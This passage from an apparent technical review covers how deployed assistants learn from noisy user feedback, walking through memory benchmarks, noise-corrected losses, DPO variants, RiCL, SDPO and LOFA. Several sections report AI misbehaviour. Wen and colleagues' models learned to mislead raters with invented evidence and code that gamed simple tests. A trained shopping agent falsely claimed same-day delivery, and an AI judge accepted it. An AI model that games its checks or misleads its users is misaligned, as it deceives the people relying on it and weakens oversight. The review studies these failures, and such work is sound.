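The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 32% to 60%. Six of the seven assistants with memory scored between 40% and 56%, within this range. If two assistants' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so a difference would need to be about 20 points to be clearly more than chance. Mem0's lead over the model without memory is only 10 points. MemoryOS scored 12%, which is too low to be explained by chance.

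All the assistants read the same 50 papers, so the researchers could have compared any two more precisely by counting the papers on which only one was right. The repeated tests also used the same papers, but chance can still move the score. If a new batch of memories changes the result on 10 of the 50 papers, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt, the score will typically move by √10/50, or about 6 points, even if the assistant has become no better or worse at judging papers in general.

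The academic and legal scores fluctuated more than the open-domain scores, and smaller test sets can't fully explain the difference. The academic and legal domains had about 240 test cases each and the open domain had about 300, so chance fluctuations would be only about a tenth larger if the cases were otherwise alike.

A better test of the domain-knowledge explanation would give the same conversations, in several random orders, to a general model and to one with legal training. It would also need more test cases. Ai and colleagues have released a version of the benchmark with all 1,000 LimitGen-Syn papers, which would provide 200 for testing and halve the standard error. Li and colleagues, with SLIFT, and Wang and colleagues, with UNO, improved results on MemoryBench by sorting feedback before training on it. But both studies grouped the tasks by length, so their results don't show whether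 interpreting feedback better helps more in law than in other domains.

### Noisy likes on legal tasks

Ai and colleagues also tested how well assistants cope with unreliable likes on legal tasks. In the simulation, the probability that a user likes an answer with score S is

P(like | S) = c · σ(1.5 · (S − S₀))

Again, σ gives a number between 0 and 1, c keeps likes as rare as they are in real services, and S₀ sets how strict the user is. With S₀ at its standard value of 7.5, users liked about 8% of answers scoring 9, about 3% of those scoring 7, and almost none of those scoring 3.

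The researchers first varied S₀. Users liked even mediocre answers when it was low and only the best ones when it was high. The two assistants with plain retrieval changed little, though they did better with strict users. A-Mem did best when S₀ was 6.5. It got worse with more lenient users and dropped sharply with very strict ones, perhaps because it benefits from a wider range of examples. Mem0 showed no clear trend.

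Next, the researchers kept S₀ fixed and added random errors to the scores before users decided whether to like an answer. As the errors grew, A-Mem and retrieval by meaning got much worse, while retrieval by wording declined only slightly. Mem0 got worse, then partly recovered at the highest noise level. A method that works well with clean likes may therefore do badly with noisy ones, so developers should test it with both.

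At the highest level, these errors changed 61% of scores, but the average change across all scores was only 0.8 points. The errors were also random, so they didn't favor answers that sounded authoritative, whereas people who can't check an answer may be swayed by an authoritative tone.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder for people to recognize.

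The researchers trained two kinds of model, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long texts by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The questions had known answers and the programming tasks came with thorough tests, an average of 34 per task, so the researchers could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other on people's ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the task.

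People then judged answers to 250 questions and 250 programming tasks, some written before training and some after, without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a program.

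| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False accept rate before training | False accept rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The researchers calculated false accept rates only on items that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing. Raters had not become careless, because they used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

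The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater had written but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

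A developer therefore can't measure a filter's false accept rate once and assume it stays the same, because an assistant that learns from approval may start giving wrong answers that are harder for the same users to recognize. Agreement between users isn't a reliable sign that an answer is correct either, since the raters' verdicts on programs correlated more with each other (0.63) than with whether the programs were correct (0.49).

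The models in the experiment were small, and the researchers did not test whether raters with more time or skill would have done better. But the raters had relevant experience and were paid to be right, so ordinary users might do worse.

### What patients can judge

The same gap appears in medicine, even without any training on approval. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated each of its answers accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. The physicians found 56% of the answers highly accurate. The researchers called the rest low-accuracy, including some that the physicians only had doubts about.

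About 100 people without medical training then rated a selection of these answers and doctors' replies, without knowing who had written them:

| Source of the answer | Rated valid | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

If a filter treats "valid" as approval and applies these rates to all 150 of GPT-3's answers, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is accurate by only 1.09 (0.95/0.87). Lesson precision would be 58%, compared with 56% for accepting every answer. Rejection is more informative. People rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the accurate ones, so about two thirds of the rejected answers would have low accuracy. In a medical assistant, a user's complaint may therefore deserve attention even when their approval should be given almost no weight.

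The participants only imagined being the patient who asked each question, so people with a real illness might be more careful, or more easily reassured. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current assistants, which make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for patients to spot.

Three physicians who knew which answers came from GPT-3 rated them clearly below the doctors' replies, while six others who did not know the source rated both about equally. This suggests a bias against AI answers, though individual differences between the physicians may explain part of the result. A developer who asks experts to check answers should still hide where they came from.

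Lay people can also disagree widely with each other. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay raters judged emotional support from language models on three qualities, labelled soothe, reframe and endorse:

| Agreement (1 is perfect) | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Between individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Between the lay average and the expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

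The lay figures in the second row use a different statistic from the others, so the gap is only approximate. Averaging several lay ratings captured some of the experts' judgments, but each answer in a chat service usually gets only one person's rating. Even experts agreed only moderately on the third quality, so hiring them would not have produced clean labels for it.

### Comparing the remedies

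Developers have five main ways to deal with users who cannot judge an answer:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of a sample | Experts' time | The answers they check | Leaves all other lessons unchecked |
| Weighting by expertise | Verifying who is an expert | Subjects with enough expert users | Experts can miss errors or disagree |
| Outcomes known later | Waiting, and linking records to conversations | Tasks with a recorded result | A bad answer can still be followed by a good result |
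| Automatic checks | Writing tests or reference answers | Tasks with a checkable result | The assistant can learn to pass a weak check |
| Abstention | Lost lessons | Any subject | The assistant may learn almost nothing |

**Expert review** gives the most direct evidence, but only for a small part of the log. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, checking 200 answers takes about 33 hours. Smaller samples may provide very little information. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on 30 documents, and the confidence intervals showed that the agreement scores were unreliable.

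Experts also need clear instructions. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored answers to 50 law exam questions from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by almost two points on average. Two lawyers agreed much more closely in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), where they checked each legal issue separately against a list. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the list may not account for the whole difference.

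Experts can also write reference answers once for other people to reuse. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers judged answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant documents. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), and the study reports that this was possible without special legal expertise. However, most questions users ask an assistant have no official answer, so someone would first have to write one.

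**Weighting by expertise** could use a verified profession instead of a rating history. But few people who ask a medical assistant about their symptoms are doctors, so most feedback would still have little weight. Experts can also misjudge answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programmers knew Python and could run the code but accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

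Claims of expertise can also mislead a language model that filters feedback. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tested how models respond when a message labelled as an expert's disagrees with their answer. Across five models, accuracy fell from 87% to 79% in medicine, from 86% to 77% in law and from 86% to 83% in science. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, lost only 3 to 5 points on a smaller set of questions. These results don't show how often real experts are right, but they suggest that a filter could accept a false correction because the user claims to be a doctor. The developer should therefore verify a user's profession separately and remove unverified claims about it from the filter's input.

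**Outcomes known later** don't depend on what the user believed at the time. Programming has many such outcomes. For example, a programmer can see whether a change passed review or was later undone. Outcomes are harder to use in medicine and law. A patient may recover despite bad advice, and a good legal argument can lose because the facts were against the client. The result may also arrive months later, when the assistant's developer no longer has the conversation or the user's permission to link it to other records. The experiments in *Learning on the Job* used outcomes that were always correct, so they don't show how much misleading outcomes would matter.

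**Automatic checks** can cover far more answers than experts can. Tests are the best option for programs, but the assistant should not be able to learn what they are. The model rewarded for passing two simple tests learned only to pass them, so a developer needs many tests and should keep some out of training.

Another language model usually checks written answers, and its reliability varies. In *Beyond Case Law*, an AI judge accepted 85% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones, which gave a lesson precision of almost 99%. It mostly erred by rejecting correct answers that lacked detail.

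AI judges were too lenient on longer legal analyses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the correct analysis and the grading criteria when it graded other models' work in a Polish legal exam. It still gave every piece a higher score than the official committee did, overlooked many of the legal weaknesses and barely separated good work from bad. The AI judges in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* were also too lenient, partly because they confused similar legal concepts. A short answer with one official solution seems much easier to check than a long argument.

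*LEXam* reached a more favourable conclusion. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, its combined AI judge scored closer to the average of two experts than the third expert did. This supports using the judge for that exam, but a judge that avoids extreme scores has an advantage in this comparison, because it will often be close to an average.

In medicine, the AI judge in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) agreed fairly well with experts (a kappa of 0.65), but it relied more on similar wording, while the experts paid more attention to clinically relevant errors. Agreement also varied by language in *HealMed* (2026), which compared an AI judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. A developer therefore has to validate an AI judge against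 experts separately for each subject and language, which brings back some of the cost of expert review.

Abstention is the easiest remedy to apply, but it can leave the assistant with little to learn from. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, assistants with the first version of the feedback sense collected 0 to 7 lessons in 14 days, while assistants that used the true outcomes collected 247 to 274. On the last day, the first group scored 40 on average and the second 62. Results varied so much between the five runs that the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

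A confidence threshold won't solve the problem in specialist fields, because users may clearly and sincerely approve of a wrong answer, like the customers who thanked an agent for tasks it had not completed. The filter would need to abstain based on the subject, even when the message is easy to interpret. For example, it could ignore a patient's approval of a diagnosis but still learn from a complaint that the explanation was confusing, which the patient can judge.

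Combining these remedies can also save effort. Experts would find more errors per hour by reviewing answers that patients rejected than by reviewing a random selection. At the rates in the study by Shekar and colleagues, about 67 of 100 rejected answers would have low accuracy, compared with 44 of 100 random ones. The developer would still need to include some random answers, because patients approved 87% of the low-accuracy answers, and reviewing only rejected answers would miss those.

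## Training on feedback that is still partly wrong

Even a strict filter accepts some bad answers, especially on tasks where the assistant is weak. If the developer can't tighten the filter without discarding most of the useful feedback, the training method has to tolerate wrong labels.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A loss function measures how far a model's prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to change the loss so that errors in the labels cancel out on average.

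Suppose a network learns from thumbs ratings to predict whether an answer is good. For a given prediction, L(good) is the loss if the label is "good", and L(bad) is the loss if it is "bad". There are two noise rates. A good answer gets a thumbs down with probability ρ₊, and a bad answer gets a thumbs up with probability ρ₋. The two must add up to less than 1. The corrected losses are

after a thumbs up: [(1 − ρ₋)·L(good) − ρ₊·L(bad)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

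after a thumbs down: [(1 − ρ₊)·L(bad) − ρ₋·L(good)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

When an answer really is good, users approve it with probability 1 − ρ₊ and reject it with probability ρ₊. In the average of the two losses, L(bad) appears once with the factor −(1 − ρ₊)ρ₊ and once with +ρ₊(1 − ρ₊), so it cancels. L(good) has the factor (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, which equals the denominator, 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. The average is therefore L(good), the loss with a correct label. The same calculation works for bad answers.

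If every answer gets a rating, ρ₋ is the false accept rate. The paid workers who checked news topics for Sharma and colleagues approved 79% of correct labels and 45% of wrong ones. This makes ρ₊ 0.21, ρ₋ 0.45 and the denominator 0.34. A thumbs up then counts as 1.62·L(good) − 0.62·L(bad), and a thumbs down as 2.32·L(bad) − 1.32·L(good). A thumbs down gets larger weights because these workers seldom rejected a correct label.

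The correction makes training less stable, because large positive and negative weights magnify chance differences between samples. If users approve good and bad answers equally often, the denominator is zero and the model can't learn anything from their feedback.

Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a method without negative weights. It multiplies the loss by 1 − α after a thumbs up and by α after a thumbs down, where α = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. For the paid workers α is 0.62, so a rejection counts about 1.6 times as much as an approval. If the two noise rates are equal, α is 0.5 and the method is equivalent to ordinary training, because the random errors don't change which label is more likely to be right. On an artificial dataset, the researchers' methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels wrong.

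### Direct preference optimisation

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the goal behind DPO. The developer wants a model π whose answers a to a request q have the highest average value of

r(q, a) − β · log(π(a|q) / π₀(a|q))

Here r is how much people like the answer, and π₀ is a reference model, usually the model before this training. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. This term is the anchor, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference.

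The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. Solving for r expresses people's liking in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus an unknown scaling term. DPO then assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in r). The unknown term is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves

m = β · [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

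DPO loss = −log σ(m)

The margin m is the log-odds that the model gives to the labelled preference. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the answer labelled as preferred ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. Then m is 0.46, and the predicted chance that people prefer the answer labelled as preferred is 61%.

The loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so if each pair has just one label, training can keep increasing m whatever the value of β, and the anchor no longer restrains the model. Each pair's gradient is also scaled by σ(−m), which is largest when the model disagrees with the label. A wrong label therefore has an especially large effect on the weights when it contradicts something the model had learned correctly.

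### Smoothing and debiasing at a noise rate of 20%

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. If ε is the noise rate, its loss is

(1 − ε) · [−log σ(m)] + ε · [−log σ(−m)]

This is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε. At a noise rate of 20%, training moves the margin toward log-odds of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and lowers it if it gets larger.

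Ray Chowdhury and colleagues instead applied the correction from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, with ε for both noise rates:

[(1 − ε) · (−log σ(m)) − ε · (−log σ(−m))] / (1 − 2ε)

At 20%, the stated preference has a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and its reverse has a weight of −0.33. The table shows how strongly each loss pulls towards the labelled answer, leaving out the common factor β.

| Current margin m | DPO | Conservative DPO | Debiased DPO |
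|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Of the three losses, the debiased loss pushes the model hardest to fit the label on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. It relies on similar pairs with opposite labels to cancel the errors. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time and a random 20% of the labels are flipped, so that 74% of the labels favour A. With many such labels, plain DPO learns a preference of 74% and conservative DPO one of 64%, while the debiased loss recovers the true 90%. The smoothing in conservative DPO makes the model too unsure, but all three methods still favour A.

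A chat log rarely contains many labels for similar pairs. On a pair that appears only once, the debiased loss has no minimum because its pull never drops below 0.33, so a large model could keep increasing the margin on a wrong label and memorize it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved their guarantee for a simpler kind of model, which scores answers by adding up fixed features.

The debiased loss also becomes unreliable as the noise rate ε approaches 50%. For a given margin m, its variance is m²·ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)². The researchers' bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The last column shows how much more data is needed to get the same bound as with clean labels.

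| Noise rate | Weight of the stated preference | Weight of its reverse | Variance | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 m² | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 m² | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 m² | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 6 m² | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 m² | 100 times |

### Why real errors do not cancel

These corrections assume that errors are random and that the developer knows how common they are. According to *RE-PO*, labels in real preference data vary in reliability because annotators differ in expertise and effort, follow inconsistent instructions, or deliberately mislead the developer. Users can also share a misconception, making most labels on that subject wrong.

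Suppose the noise rate is 5% on four fifths of the questions and 80% on the rest. The average is 20%, so the developer sets ε to 20%. On the questions where most users are mistaken, the debiased loss equals, on average, the loss from a log in which every label favours the wrong answer. Conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, also learns the wrong answer, but with a confidence of only 68%. Smoothing is therefore the safer choice when a developer suspects that many users make the same errors, although it can't correct them.

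Small errors in the estimated noise rates can also distort the corrected loss. In the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, lay people approved 95% of GPT-3's accurate answers and 87% of its low-accuracy ones. With these rates, the denominator of the corrected loss would be 0.08, and each rejection would count as 11.9·L(bad) − 10.9·L(good). If the real false accept rate were 90% instead of 87%, the weights should be 19 and −18. Even an audit with 300 bad answers could not distinguish these cases, because its estimate would be uncertain by about 4 points either way.

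Natarajan et al. and Ray Chowdhury et al. both suggest choosing the noise rates by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But if the held-out labels contain the same misconceptions as the training labels, this may favour the model that learned those misconceptions best. A developer would need at least some held-out examples with true outcomes.

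*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes training the assistant to match a reward model's estimates instead of the raw labels. A more cautious version has an extra KL penalty. These methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

### How much damage the noise does

*ROPO* (2024) reports that studies have found noise rates of 20–40% in preference data, whether people or language models chose the preferred answers. It also cites earlier work in which a 10% increase in the noise rate could lower DPO's win rate by 30%. Both figures are probably percentage points. A drop that large is hard to explain if random errors only weaken a preference. Much of it may come from training on limited data, where the model can memorize individual labels.

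Ray Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped some of the preferences in two datasets, one about generated film reviews and the other Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. DPO got much worse at high noise rates, while the debiased version was more robust than plain or conservative DPO. The flips matched the method's assumptions, so the results show that the correction works under the conditions it was designed for.

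*Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how noisy feedback affects models that keep learning. The models, based on LLaMA-7B, had to identify the relation between two things named in a sentence, such as a person and a birthplace. New relations arrived in ten stages. The researchers used randomly chosen wrong labels to simulate users' mistaken corrections. The table shows average accuracy over all ten stages at the end of training. RiCL is the researchers' own method.

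| Training | TACRED, 20% noise | TACRED, 40% noise | FewRel, 20% noise | FewRel, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after another | 64.7% | 59.7% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| With replay and a noise-tolerant method | 73.0% | 58.4% | 81.7% | 63.1% |
| RiCL | 82.7% | 79.6% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| All stages at once | 83.6% | 77.2% | 90.3% | 82.6% |

The noise-tolerant method in the second row helped a lot at 20% noise, but at 40% noise on TACRED it did slightly worse than ordinary training. So a method that works at one noise rate may fail at another.

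RiCL still reached 74% on TACRED when half of the labels were wrong. A classifier can learn from such labels because each TACRED stage has four main relations. If the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong relations, the correct label is still about three times as common as any one of them. Thumbs ratings have only two options, so 50% random errors leave no information. Noise rates from tasks with many labels therefore don't carry over to choices between two answers.

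### Separating clean from noisy samples over time

RiCL uses a second model, the purifier, to decide which labels to believe. New examples arrive in batches, each with the assistant's label and a person's correction, and RiCL processes them as follows:

1. It trains the purifier on the new batch with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.
2. For each example, it subtracts the purifier's highest score for any other label from its score for the person's label. If the result is zero or more, it provisionally treats the example as clean. Otherwise it treats it as noisy.
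3. When the buffer is full, it repeats the calculation with the newest purifier. Examples with the same result both times go into permanent stores of clean or noisy examples, and RiCL discards the rest.
4. It trains the assistant on the clean examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference pairs. Each pair sets the person's label against another label that the model considers likely.
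5. It uses noisy examples without their labels. By deleting or swapping words, it makes several versions of a sentence and trains the model to represent them similarly.

The purifier relies on correct labels becoming easier to predict as the model sees more examples, while random errors stay hard to predict. But rare, correct feedback can also stay hard to predict. Suppose a museum has moved its closing time from six to eight. If the purifier has learned from hundreds of earlier messages that the museum closes at six, it will probably classify the first correct reports as noisy in both checks, and the assistant will never learn from these labels. Later reports may change an early report's result to clean by the second check, but RiCL discards any example whose two results differ. By contrast, a shared misconception is common enough for the purifier to learn and accept as clean.

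Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the purifier for evenly distributed errors and that it may not handle biased or malicious feedback. In their own test, removing it lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on TACRED and 1.7 on FewRel, which does not support their claim that it is "indispensable". It did more to prevent forgetting. On TACRED, the average loss of accuracy on earlier stages was 6.8 points without it and 1.7 with it. A developer could keep the stable disagreements for an expert to check, since they may include both mistakes and new information.

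### Learning from hindsight

The methods above reduce each reaction to a label. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the words of the feedback.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then replies "Don't include n" after seeing the code. SDPO gives the same model the request again, this time with the feedback. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it calculates how probable each token of its old answer is now. In this role it is called the teacher, and the model without the feedback is called the student. The difference for each token is

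advantage = log [π(token | request, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | request, earlier tokens)]

The original code ends the range at "n + 1". If the probability of "+ 1" falls from 90% to 9% once the model has read the feedback, its advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3. The function's name is about as probable as before, so its advantage is near zero. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which remain fixed during the update. The loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher, added up over the tokens:

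SDPO loss = Σ KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

The next time someone makes a similar request, the model should be less likely to include n, even without a complaint.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each request and is rewarded for those that score above the group's average. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which part was wrong. For programming problems, the feedback was error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of these problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO.

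SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO with smaller models, and did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weak model may not interpret feedback well enough to identify which tokens to change. Combining the two methods helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt larger ones.

### From error messages to real users

Unlike failed tests, users' messages may be unreliable evidence. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to about 50,000 interactions from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, using each user's next message as feedback without sorting the messages or writing improved answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the training was off-policy. The researchers note that this makes the loss a biased approximation of the original.

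They repeated the experiment with conversations randomly selected from WildChat. WildFeedback contains only about 3% of WildChat, chosen for signs of feedback, so the comparison shows how much it helps to select conversations. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
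| ArenaHard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on random conversations neither helped nor hurt much. Selecting conversations gave slightly better results on all five tests. The two Olmo models tested improved only a little. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on difficult ArenaHard prompts. With supervised fine-tuning on the logged answers instead of SDPO, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains did not come from copying those answers.

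The training could still have helped for reasons unrelated to what users wrote. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested SDPO on programming tasks with and without feedback from running the code. SDPO scored higher without the feedback (30.4% against 26.3%), and did so in all three runs, although the results with feedback varied widely. Kleine Buening and colleagues could check for this by shuffling the follow-up messages between conversations and retraining.

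### When feedback changes little, and when it misleads

SDPO can ignore an irrelevant message without a separate filter. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the new question contains no information about how to write the email. The tokens in the email keep nearly the same probabilities, so their advantages are close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the advantages for unrelated follow-ups. Occasionally the values were slightly positive, which would reinforce an answer just because the user changed the subject. They examined 24 interactions in total, including both relevant and unrelated follow-ups, which is too few to show how often this happens.

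A related message can do more damage. If a user asks for green bars, the teacher will make green more probable in the original plot, and the student may learn to use green for everyone. Li and colleagues avoid this in SLIFT by showing the teacher only the requirements they extract from a message. False corrections are harder to handle. If a user wrongly insists that the museum closes at eight, a model that tends to follow corrections will make "eight" more probable, and SDPO will train the assistant to give that answer even when no user has suggested it.

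Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes how much the user likes the answer. Like thumbs ratings, it can therefore reward wrong answers that users like. They also warn that SDPO cannot distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. In a personalization test, Qwen3-4B needed only 50 interactions to learn a simulated user's writing preferences well enough that a judge preferred its answers to the original model's over 85% of the time. A manipulative user might be able to change a model just as quickly.

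*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) limits the teacher's influence by using SDPO only for answers that fail a correctness check and GRPO for those that pass. This prevents the teacher's mistakes from changing correct answers, but most conversations have no such check.

### The anchor as part of the loss

An anchor can limit the damage even when no correctness check exists. Li and colleagues add one to the SDPO loss:

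loss = KL(student ‖ teacher) + λ · KL(student ‖ base model)

Both parts are averages over the tokens of the logged answer. The teacher is the base model with the feedback, while the second part uses the base model without it. A larger λ keeps the student closer to its original behaviour. If λ is 1 and there are two possible tokens, the student's optimal log-odds are halfway between the teacher's and the base model's. In the programming example, the base model gives "+ 1" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 9%, so the student's optimal probability is about 49%.

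The anchor weakens the effect of both correct and false feedback, because it depends only on how far the model has moved. It mainly helps by reducing how much one piece of false feedback can change the assistant. If many users repeat a correction, the developer can check it and then train on it with a smaller λ.

A teacher that changes along with the student also needs to stay stable. When Hübotter and colleagues used the latest student as the teacher, training eventually broke down and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with the original model as a fixed teacher, and 50.6% with a teacher kept close to the original model. The last result suggests that a teacher can improve during training if it doesn't change too fast. Stability matters more when updates continue for months, because small errors can accumulate.

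### Purchases and remarks in an online shop

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with this kind of self-distillation in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*. They used logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their method, LOFA, has two stages, and both train Qwen3-8B.

The first stage trains the model on 6,303 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model reads the conversation and the products the search tool found, then recommends a ranked list. GRPO compares five attempts. An attempt that ranks the purchased product in position k gets a reward of 1/log₂(k + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. The reward is 0 if the product is not in the top ten and −1 if the answer is in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues call purchases explicit feedback, but they are implicit under the definitions used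 so far.

The second stage learns from 7,437 reactions to individual answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, sorts customers' next messages into five groups:

- complaints that the answer ignored a stated requirement
- requirements that the assistant could have worked out from the context
- rejections without a reason
- preferences that the customer revealed by comparing products
- changes of subject or abandoned tasks, which LOFA discards

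For the other messages, DeepSeek also explains what was probably wrong. The teacher is Qwen3-8B with the old answer, the customer's message and DeepSeek's explanation added to its input. The student writes a new answer, and the teacher's probabilities show which tokens to change.

The researchers tested LOFA on 698 other sessions with purchases and 812 other reactions. DeepSeek decided whether each new answer solved the customer's problem.

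| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Imitating logged answers | 28.7% | 60.3% | 40.6% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Customers' messages only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Messages, then purchases | 42.0% | 86.0% | 59.2% |
| Purchases, then messages | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

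Purchases mainly taught the model what customers buy, and messages taught it how to respond to what customers say. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from purchases first works best, but the evidence is weak. The success rates in the last column differ by only 1 point between the two orders, and their standard error is about 1.7 points. The difference in the top-ten results is larger, at about 3 points, but could still be partly due to chance.

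Leaving out the requirements the assistant could have inferred lowered the success rate most, from 60.2% to 56.5%. But these requirements made up about two thirds of the training examples, so the drop doesn't show that each one was especially informative. Leaving out rejections without a reason lowered the success rate to 58.0%.

Some of those apparent rejections may not have been rejections. When a conversation ends, LOFA replaces the missing next message with a note about whether the customer bought anything. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asked for clothes that could arrive the same day, then left without replying or buying. The researchers treat this as complete rejection. That is plausible here, since the assistant had offered products that would arrive the next day, but other customers may leave because they want to think about it or compare prices elsewhere.

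The same example shows why the success rates need an independent check. The trained model replied that it had selected products for same-day delivery, and DeepSeek judged the problem solved. But the reply recommended products from two of the brands that the original answer had listed as arriving the next day. DeepSeek had also sorted the training feedback and written the explanations, so the model may have learned to produce responses that DeepSeek rates as good. Zhang and colleagues could test this by comparing the promised delivery dates with the shop's records.

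## Keeping repeated updates from degrading the assistant

Most of the methods described so far learn once from a fixed log. A deployed assistant may update every night or, like Cursor's Composer, every few hours, and users then react to the updated model's answers. If the model learns something wrong in one update, its answers can get worse, and so can what it learns from users' reactions to them.

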